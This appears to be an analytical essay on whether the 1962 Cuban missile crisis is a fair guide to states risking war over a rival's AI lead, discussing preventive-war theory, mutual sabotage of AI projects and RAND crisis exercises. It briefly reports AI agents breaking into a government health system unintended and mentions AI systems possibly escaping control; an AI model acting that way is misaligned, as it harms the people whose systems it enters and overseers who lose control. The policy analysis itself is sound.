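# Where the Cuban missile analogy fails for a rival's approach to decisive AI

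## The 1962 crisis and its comparison with an AI race

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. It was the closest the two countries have come to nuclear war. Some writers on AI now treat the crisis as a precedent. They reason that the American president accepted a real chance of nuclear war because he would not let a rival change the balance of power, and that a government might accept a similar chance if it saw a rival about to gain an overwhelming lead through AI.

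Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the comparison in a single sentence, after giving reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. States have started wars before because they feared a rival's growing power. But superintelligent AI is still a theoretical possibility, so policymakers will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme. Strikes on its data centres might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either going to war with the other over "ostensibly harmless activity". Even so, states "might be prepared to risk nuclear war, as the United States did" over Cuba, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage. Rendall and his co-authors think this especially likely if it were "evident" that the rival's leading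 AIs were improving themselves at an explosive rate.

That is a cautious claim, since it describes the risk a government would run without predicting what the government would do. It also depends heavily on the threat being "evident". Photographs made the threat evident in 1962, but it is not obvious what would do so for AI.

Other writers take different lessons from the crisis. In *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, an essay for Britain's Channel 4 News, Siobhan Kennedy (2026) wrote during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that "many are drawing parallels" between the two. Kennedy worries about misunderstanding. AI agents from the American company OpenAI had broken into an Australian government health system without anyone at the company intending it, and the Chinese government might mistake a similar break-in for an American attack. She is therefore interested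 in a "notification system" between the two governments, much like the telephone hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after 1962. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions the crisis only to show how near the world came to nuclear war, before proposing that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A hotline would be a sensible precaution whether or not AI progress resembles missiles in Cuba, but the claim about what leaders would risk depends much more on that resemblance.

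### The crisis in outline

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter another American invasion attempt. Work on the launch sites began in late summer. American surveillance flights found a general arms build-up, and on 4 September President John F. Kennedy publicly warned against bringing in offensive weapons. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him about the photographs at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October, and the president's principal advisers met three hours later.

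Kennedy and his advisers argued in secret for most of a week. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted an air strike and then an invasion, while others preferred stern warnings. Kennedy settled on a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade legally assumed a state of war. He announced it on television on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets dismantle the bases and remove the weapons. Two days later some Soviet ships began to turn back, but the sites were nearly ready for use and American forces went to an alert level just short of war. On 27 October air defences in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot.

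To settle the crisis, Kennedy publicly offered a pledge not to invade Cuba if the missiles left, while his brother Robert, the attorney general, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would go within four or five months. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that the Soviet Union would dismantle and remove its missiles, and on 8 November a Soviet negotiator reported that all 42 had left Cuba. Because Castro would not admit inspectors, American naval vessels were to draw alongside the departing ships and photograph them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Kennedy lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw a force of bombers as well. The American missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

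### What a decisive lead would mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Rendall and his co-authors set the bar a little higher, at the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all such tasks. Neither definition includes weapons, so the strategic worry comes from what a state might do with such a system and how fast it might develop one.

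The speed would come from what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. They ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then 10,000 copies of it. On paper, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. They assume a much smaller gain in practice, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A short lead could therefore matter. If one country began a recursion six months before its rival and progress ran at ten times the present rate, it would be five years ahead, at today's pace, by the time the rival began. It is uncertain whether research would speed up that much. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already in the share of AI engineering that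 coding agents now do, but they also cite sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist the state that holds it. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose own version is more extreme. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, quotes him as meaning enough of a technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination". The comparison with Cuba depends on whether the other side's nuclear weapons still work as a deterrent, and Hendrycks and his co-authors use that test to distinguish two kinds of lead. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could coerce its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but could not safely threaten their survival. With a "strategic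 monopoly" it could, perhaps because AI had found a way to locate every hidden submarine or shoot down every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. If he is right, the lead that is supposed to make leaders desperate may never exist, though they might still fear it.

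A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to forestall an imminent attack. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age. The air strike that the Joint Chiefs wanted in 1962 would also have been at least largely preventive. Kennedy chose a milder option, a quarantine that stopped ships and left the first violent move to Khrushchev. He therefore set a precedent for coercion at the risk of war rather than preventive attack.

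### The race in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, but estimates of its lead vary. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported in September that Western experts generally put its best models around six months ahead of China's. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months and named American export controls on chips as one of the causes. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because a small difference in test scores can take many months to close. But each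 would give a government a different impression of how worried it should be.

Writers also disagree over whether the United States and China are in a race at all. Volz and Metz describe a contest that both governments see as decisive for military, technological and economic power. Rendall and colleagues find it "far from clear" that China is racing. They see less secrecy and looser control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed Nvidia, the American chipmaker, to sell some advanced chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. The disagreement is partly about what the race is for. China can compete hard in AI as an industry without trying to be first to superintelligence, and only the attempt at superintelligence raises the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage.

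Estimates of when superintelligence might arrive vary even more widely. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall et al., 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027, according to *I was seriously wrong* (Croxton, 2026). On that timetable, governments would have very little time to work out what they could not tolerate, let alone tell each other.

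### Four contrasts

Set beside the missiles, AI progress differs in four ways that bear on what a worried government could do about it.

- A spy plane could photograph the missile sites. AI progress happens largely in software and in research inside companies, and Rendall and colleagues themselves observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".
- The missiles were discrete objects. Each was in Cuba or it was not, and the total came to 42. AI systems get better by degrees, and no particular model need mark the point at which a lead becomes decisive.
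- The Soviet Union had deployed the missiles forward, to a third country about 90 miles from Florida. China and the United States develop AI mostly at home, on machines that also do a great deal of ordinary civilian work.
- Khrushchev could reverse the deployment by crating up the missiles and shipping them back. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that its owners can copy, and researchers who give up a data centre still know how they built what ran in it.

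Forward deployment was important to the American case against the missiles. In the televised *Cuban Missile Crisis Address* (1962), Kennedy conceded that Americans were used to living on "the bull's-eye" of Soviet missiles based in the Soviet Union or in submarines. He objected to the sudden and secret decision to station such weapons "outside of Soviet soil" for the first time. By that standard, a data centre in China looks more like the missiles Americans had learned to live with than the ones in Cuba.

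The contrasts raise two questions. One is whether leaders would have a trigger, meaning an observable event that they treat as requiring action. In 1962 the arrival of missiles was such an event, and because Kennedy had warned against it in advance it was also a red line, a trigger announced to the rival beforehand. If progress is gradual and mostly out of sight, a government may never get a morning like that of 16 October, when there was suddenly something to decide. The other question is whether there would be a remedy, a step that removes the threat and restores the earlier balance. Kennedy's address named one. It called for the prompt dismantling and withdrawal of the weapons under United Nations observers, and said that the quarantine would stay until that happened. Khrushchev therefore knew what would satisfy the Americans, and so did they. (The real crisis was messier than this, since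 American knowledge of what was in Cuba had gaps.)

### Motive and means

These differences do not by themselves make the analogy useless. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of such work tend to object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the development, and that its course is fast and uncertain. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they do not rule out the comparison, because many of the 43 works use it in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. For example, it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why.

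Comparing two decisions means comparing what the decision-makers fear, what they can find out, and what they are able to do. Decisions can be alike in one of these respects and differ in the others. Suppose two householders both dread a flood. One lives beside a canal with a depth mark on the wall and a sluice gate he can shut. The other has groundwater seeping up under the cellar floor. Even if they are equally frightened and willing to spend the same amount to stay dry, the first man's record of shutting the gate in time would be a poor guide to what the second will do.

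The claim about AI and nuclear war can fail in this way. Suppose an American or Chinese leader came to fear a rival's AI as much as Kennedy feared the missiles. The events of 1962 would then be some evidence of how much danger that leader might tolerate, but weaker evidence that the leader would act, because Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and a demand that the other side could meet. Lacking these would not guarantee restraint. A frightened government with no clear trigger might wait until it was too late, or it might act early, on a rumour. With no remedy to ask for, it might also aim at much more than the removal of a particular machine. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

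Even the similarity in motive between the two cases is an assumption. Kennedy told Americans that the missiles added to a danger they already faced, and that the country could not accept the change if its "courage" and "commitments" were to be trusted again. He did not say that the missiles would leave the United States unable to resist, as a rival's decisive strategic advantage would by definition. Leaders in the AI case could therefore well be more afraid than Kennedy was, provided that they believed in the threat at all.

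## The case that leaders would act as Kennedy did

Leaders might run Kennedy's risks again without being reckless or misreading each other. Political scientists developed the core of this argument in work unrelated to AI, to explain why a state would start a war against a rival that had not yet done anything to it.

### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fail to reach it is that nobody can enforce it. No court or police force stands above states, so a promise holds only while the state that made it still wants to keep it.

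Fearon's simplest case has two states, A and B, dividing something of value in each of an endless series of periods. State A is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂, a higher number, from the next period on. In each period A makes a demand, B accepts it or fights, and the winner of a war gets its way for good. Once A is stronger it will demand as much as B would give up rather than fight, and nothing A says today can change that. The most A can do is let B have everything in the first period. B attacks anyway if

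δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the cost of war to B, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that each state gives to the next period compared with the present one. Roughly, B attacks if its expected decline is large compared with what a war would cost it.

Some invented numbers show how much danger this can justify. Let the prize be worth 1 per period and δ be 0.9, making the prize worth 10 over the whole future. A's chance of winning a war is 50 percent now and will be 90 percent later. If B fights now, it can expect half of the 10, minus its losses from the war. If B waits, and war is destructive enough that B would accept any later demand rather than fight, it gets 1 in the first period and nothing afterwards. (The formula ignores the fact that A can't demand more than the whole prize, so the payoffs have to be compared directly.) B does better by fighting as long as its expected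 losses from war are below 4. Suppose those losses come entirely from the chance of the war going nuclear, and B counts a nuclear war as a loss of 100, ten times the value of everything in dispute. B would then accept a 3 percent chance of nuclear war but not a 5 percent chance. A leader who would never choose nuclear war might therefore rationally choose some risk of it, and Rendall and colleagues suggest no more than that.

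B need not expect A to attack it later, because in Fearon's account the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger. Kennedy's worry that nobody would trust American commitments again if the missiles stayed was partly this kind of fear. B also need not doubt A's intentions, since the two states in the model understand each other perfectly and the problem is that A cannot bind its future behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same point about AI in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

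The problem would disappear if B could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, because A would then gain nothing by growing stronger. Fearon mentions this only briefly, but it is central for nuclear powers. A hidden arsenal that can destroy an attacker comes about as close to such a commitment as a state can, at least against demands that threaten its survival. This is one reason ordinary economic growth in China or the United States should not drive the other to war. But a decisive strategic advantage would by definition take that protection away.

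Fearon's other main explanation for war is secrecy. Before the war of 1904, Japanese leaders knew their forces were better than the Russians supposed. But they could not explain how they planned to win without spoiling the plan, and the Russians would not have believed them if they had simply announced their strength. A government with a secret lead in AI would be in a similar position. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to AI and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

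Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced preventive wars, first-strike attacks and fights over strategic territory to a commitment problem caused by large, rapid shifts in power. Powell showed that if the shift is large and fast enough, the state that gains from it is certain to want to break its earlier promises. A slow rise gives the two sides time to adjust their terms a little each year. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, place Dale Copeland's work from 2000 in the same tradition, in which powerful states start wars to forestall their own decline, but they object that economic shifts of the required size and speed are "exceedingly rare". An intelligence recursion that fitted a decade of progress into a year would presumably be one of these rare shifts. Without a recursion, the theory gives much less reason to expect war over AI. It still gives some,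 because Powell also argues that a state may fight without any sudden shift if deterring a rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once.

The history of 1914 fits a modest version of the theory. German leaders feared that Russia's military power would keep growing. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held them to it once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Berlin "much more willing to risk war", though he does not conclude that it caused the First World War by itself. The comparison with Cuba requires only a willingness to risk war, since Kennedy did not set out to start one either.

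### A threat against AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A state is in danger when a rival races towards superintelligence, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and the AI may threaten everyone, including the rival's allies, if it doesn't. The second danger gives other states a motive to intervene that no promise of good behaviour could remove, since a sincere rival could still lose control. They therefore expect states to disable such a project before it succeeds. In the resulting standoff, each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

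A state would sabotage a rival's AI project in stages. First, its spies would find out what the rival is building and where. Next would come covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with the training data or hackers degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and then use missiles. In the worst case, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that missile strikes would be necessary, since they expect the milder measures to work.

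A ladder like this deters rivals only if their AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that at present they are both. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. A capable intelligence service could get past the security at most AI companies, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on getting ahead. Critics dispute whether sabotage would stop a determined rival for long. A state might also be able to see a data centre without knowing what the researchers inside have achieved.

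Other critics think MAIM would itself make the world more dangerous. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that governments can see little of each other's AI development and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems raise the odds of conflict, but they attribute them to the race for superintelligence, which would leave states frightened and badly informed even without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. MAIM is supposed to make this competition more orderly by having states signal what they would do, discuss their limits and eventually let each other verify what they are building.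 Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was meant to prevent a weapon from being built rather than to retaliate for its use.

This seems a fair defence of the proposal, because a policy is not to blame for fears that would exist without it. But it makes the argument depend more on the original prediction, which Hendrycks and Khoja state very strongly. They write that among rational states that do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". The theory of preventive war does not support this. In Fearon's model, a rational state weighs its decline against the cost of fighting and gives way if the cost is high enough. Iran had no nuclear weapons to raise that cost.

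Much of the evidence for MAIM also concerns the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that spying on a rival's AI companies and preparing cyberattacks on its data centres is ordinary work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which need little excuse to do it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models an American-Chinese race in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, though cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend. Such sabotage carries far less risk than Kennedy took, because a government could spoil a rival's training runs for years without having to decide whether to risk war.

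### When an attack is most likely

Two RAND researchers have tried to say under what conditions a government would go further. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set aside the question of whether AGI will arrive soon and ask what its approach would do to relations between states. They then work through three scenarios for a preventive attack. Their framework has four variables:

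- the kind of shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well the different preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The last of these covers the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without fighting, which is the unwelcome peace in Fearon's model.

The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, became widely known among AI researchers partly through a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to the passages quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's lead will last. Leaders would also have to believe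 that force could prevent this and would not bring on a general war with the same result. If they believed all this, they "might roll the iron dice". Slow adoption would make an attack less likely, because a state that expects AI to spread gradually through economies and armies can also expect to catch up.

Clark points out that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack someone over it, but keeping them uninformed hardly seems acceptable either.

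That is a lot for a leader to believe at once, and Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a country appears more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This raises the question of which country is in Kennedy's position in the comparison with Cuba.

Kennedy led the stronger nuclear power, and the missiles in Cuba threatened to narrow an American lead. His closest counterpart would be the leader of a state that already had AGI, or expected to have it shortly, and that threatened a rival for catching up. Such a leader would have some direct knowledge of what the technology could do, and might hope that it would blunt any retaliation. The analogy is usually applied instead to a country that is falling behind and risks war to stop a rival from pulling away for good.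 Its leader would have neither of these advantages, though probably much more to fear. So if 1962 is a guide here at all, it may tell us more about what Washington would do to stay ahead than about what Beijing would do to avoid being left behind.

The RAND researchers and the proponents of MAIM also give opposite advice about how to reduce the danger. Burdette and Demelash, in the passages that Clark quotes, recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", reasoning that states are less tempted by attacks that would probably fail. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because their scheme depends on each side being able to stop the other. Each pair may be right about a different stage. A rival gains little by attacking a programme that is already thoroughly protected. But while the protection is being built, the rival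 can see that it is losing its last chance to attack, and in Fearon's model that is when attacking is better than waiting.

### What leaders would have to believe

Fearon's doubts about a decisive lead count against applying his own theory to AI. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A disarming first strike and a perfect missile defence are both enormously complex, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The other side could build decoys, act unpredictably, disconnect its systems from computer networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a massive lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a rival that matched it in nuclear arms.

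Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe. A disarming first strike may be a fantasy, but fear that a rival is close to achieving one could still lead to a preventive attack. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state in that position may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". This answers Fearon's objection, but the argument now depends on whether leaders will come to believe something that may well be false and that nobody can demonstrate to them. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments have to guess at each other's abilities and intentions. But a leader who is guessing might equally avoid a step that could end in nuclear war.

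The available evidence does not suggest that American and Chinese leaders are close to holding the beliefs on Burdette and Demelash's list. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. In May 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. It does not look as though each suspects the other of being a year away from power that no rival could counter, although leaders who did suspect this would also have good reason to talk.

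Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. Even so, CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS would not propose rehearsing an intervention it thought absurd. The report divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. But it concedes that these phases might blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". This is a serious problem, because it is hard to rehearse when to intervene without being able to tell which phase has been reached. The report therefore also calls for better ways to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems.

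The report also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. Theft would be much less dangerous than war, and Kennedy had no similar option, since stealing the plans of the Soviet missiles would not have removed them from Cuba. Fearon points out that pressure for preventive war can fall if the sources of power can pass reliably from one state to another. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its neighbours make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. A trained model is easier to hand over or steal than a province. A government that expected to get its rival's AI within months would have much less reason to risk a war over it.

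Washington does not seem to have settled what it would do. In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the RAND researcher Mitre (2025) asked how the American government would respond if the Chinese got ahead by surprise, and urged it to have plans ready. RAND has also put the question to players in a series of crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which participants advised a fictional president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it said amounted to AGI, and asked the government for support.

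The participants' responses depended heavily on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Views about this advantage also affected how seriously participants took options that might help American AI at the expense of stability between the United States and China. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. This is roughly what preventive-war theory predicts. But many of the measures participants favoured, such as capital investment and looser energy rules, were ways to speed up American AI development without attacking another country.

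The exercises are weak evidence about what a real president would do. Girven, who works on them at RAND, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". By his count the team had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people a session. In October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers had most of a week to argue over a decision with real consequences.

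Evidence about the public is thinner still. In a small survey experiment, 40 Americans imagined that they were president and decided whether to order a pre-emptive military strike on China after an AI breakthrough. Ninety percent of the conservatives ordered the strike, compared with 20 percent of the liberals. These figures are weak evidence because each rests on perhaps 20 people, the respondents had nothing to lose, and the experimenter was testing something else, whether a vivid crisis would change attitudes to international cooperation, and found that it did not. Across this study and a companion study with 39 people, both groups agreed strongly that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, though people would probably say the same about sole control of almost anything. If the split over the strike is real, the same news from China could lead one American administration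 to attack and another to negotiate.

The survey and the RAND scenario also made the decision easier than it would be in reality, because both gave people something definite to react to. The survey respondents knew a breakthrough had happened. The RAND players had intelligence reports of a Chinese programme with a budget and a deadline, and even they had to judge first whether the technical claims were true.

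## The case that they would lack a trigger and a remedy

Real leaders might have neither definite news of a rival's advance nor any useful way to respond to it. Critics of MAIM tend to list these problems as separate objections, but they are stronger together. A leader with a sure way to stop the rival might act on poor evidence, and a leader who was certain of the danger might try an unreliable remedy. A leader with neither advantage has much less reason to risk a war than one who lacks only one of them.

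### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that within a decade the race for superintelligence could bring confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis. The weapons might be more powerful, and there would be "far less clarity about the geopolitical rules of engagement". They name seven things that make nuclear deterrence work and ask whether a threat to sabotage AI projects would share them.

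| What nuclear deterrence relies on | Whether threats against AI projects have it |
|---|---|
| A clear red line | No. A rival can advance in small steps, none of them plainly one too many |
| An attack that the victim can see coming | No. A developer might hide a project, and outsiders who found it might misjudge its power |
| Knowing who attacked | No. Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
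| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Unclear. Sabotage might fail, or the developer might rebuild |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear. AI systems might escape it |
| Both sides understanding all of this | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. It doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and a developer who fears sabotage may hold back without knowing who would carry it out. That is a good answer on attribution and retaliation, but a state that plans to act first still has to know when to act and be able to act effectively.

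An attack would also break a strong norm. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is true, but it came to sound sensible only after the destruction of two cities and an arms race. The victim might also retaliate. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than test whether the United States would follow through.

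Delaney has since put numbers on these doubts in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and they are less sceptical than the title of the joint essay. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months, by means that could range from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as its proponents describe. They also imply a 42 percent chance of effective Chinese sabotage or attack, which is too high to count on Chinese restraint. The multiplication treats the three estimates as largely independent, but Delaney concedes that they are linked, since China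 would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate.

### No obvious moment to attack

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on which Wildeford and Delaney drew, links the two weaknesses. Mazarr restates its objections in a 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about the other side's progress would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because "there's no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could probably prevent the attack.

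A weak trigger makes a weak remedy worse. A leader who doubts the evidence will want to wait for more, but while the leader waits, the rival gets closer to the point at which nobody can stop it. The best evidence may therefore arrive too late to act on.

The three RAND authors expect this to make both governments nervous. Each would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This worry makes more sense as one about deliberate decisions that leaders take on bad information than as a prediction of accidental war, because Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. It then also fits Wildeford and Delaney's claims that AI could be more dangerous than Cuba and that governments may well fail to act on the threat.

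The objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to missile strikes, not to the quieter sabotage that MAIM's proponents prefer. But it is unclear whether such sabotage would prevent much of the loss if the rival is determined to continue.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how the quality of the evidence and the quality of the remedy combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a leader can either attack a rival's AI programme or do nothing, and let

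- p be the probability that the rival's advance is real and decisive
- L be the loss if the advance is real and decisive and the leader does nothing
- s be the share of that loss which an attack would avert
- C be the cost of attacking, including the risk of nuclear war, which the leader bears whether or not the danger was real.

Doing nothing costs pL on average. Attacking costs C plus whatever part of the loss the attack fails to avert, which is p(1 − s)L on average. The leader does better by attacking if C + p(1 − s)L is less than pL, or in other words if

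p > C/(sL)

Let L be 100 and C be 30. If an attack would avert 90 percent of the loss, the leader should attack once p is above 0.33. If it would avert only 40 percent, p has to be above 0.75. If it would avert 25 percent, p has to be above 1.2. No probability can exceed 1, so no evidence would make the attack worthwhile, not even a public announcement by the rival that it had built superintelligence and meant to use it.

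The same formula gives the largest risk of war that a leader should accept, because attacking is worthwhile only while C is below psL. Suppose, as in the earlier example based on Fearon's model, that the leader counts a nuclear war as ten times as bad as losing everything in dispute, and ignore every other harm from attacking. With p and s both at 0.9, the leader could accept about an 8 percent chance of nuclear war. With both at 0.45, the limit is about 2 percent, so halving the quality of both the evidence and the remedy cuts the acceptable risk to a quarter.

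The probability p combines two of the leader's beliefs, that the rival's progress is real and that it would be decisive. If the leader is 80 percent sure that the progress is real, but sees only an even chance that it would be decisive if real, then p is 0.4. Perfect spying on the rival's laboratories could raise the 80 percent to 100, but p would still be only 0.5, too low to justify an attack that averts 40 percent of the loss. No spy could find out whether superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent, because nobody in the laboratory would know either.

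A strong remedy also makes a mistaken attack more likely. At a threshold of 0.33, the leader attacks even if the danger is nearly twice as likely to be imaginary as real. The vulnerability MAIM depends on would therefore also lower the standard of proof for attacking a state that made a bid for dominance, or only appeared to.

Cheap sabotage can be worthwhile at a lower p than war. If a cyberattack costs only 2 and averts 10 percent of the loss, the leader needs p to exceed only 0.2. Mueller similarly observes that there is little incentive not to try a cheap attack, even if it will probably fail. A weak trigger and a weak remedy therefore give much more reason to doubt that leaders would run Kennedy's risks than to doubt that governments would interfere with each other's AI.

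### What the numbers leave out

The model has only one decision-maker, so it treats C as fixed, but C depends on how the rival replies. A leader might hope that the rival would hold back for fear of losing its own AI programme in return, or would at worst retaliate in kind. Rehman and his colleagues doubt that such a threat would deter a state that was losing the race, because it might gladly accept the loss of its own programme if the leading state lost a more valuable one. The leading state would then have to threaten something worse than damage to AI, which makes escalation more likely. C may also rise with s, since a rival has more reason to hit back after an attack that crippled its programme. Root's two-player model of the race suits this problem better than a formula for one side.

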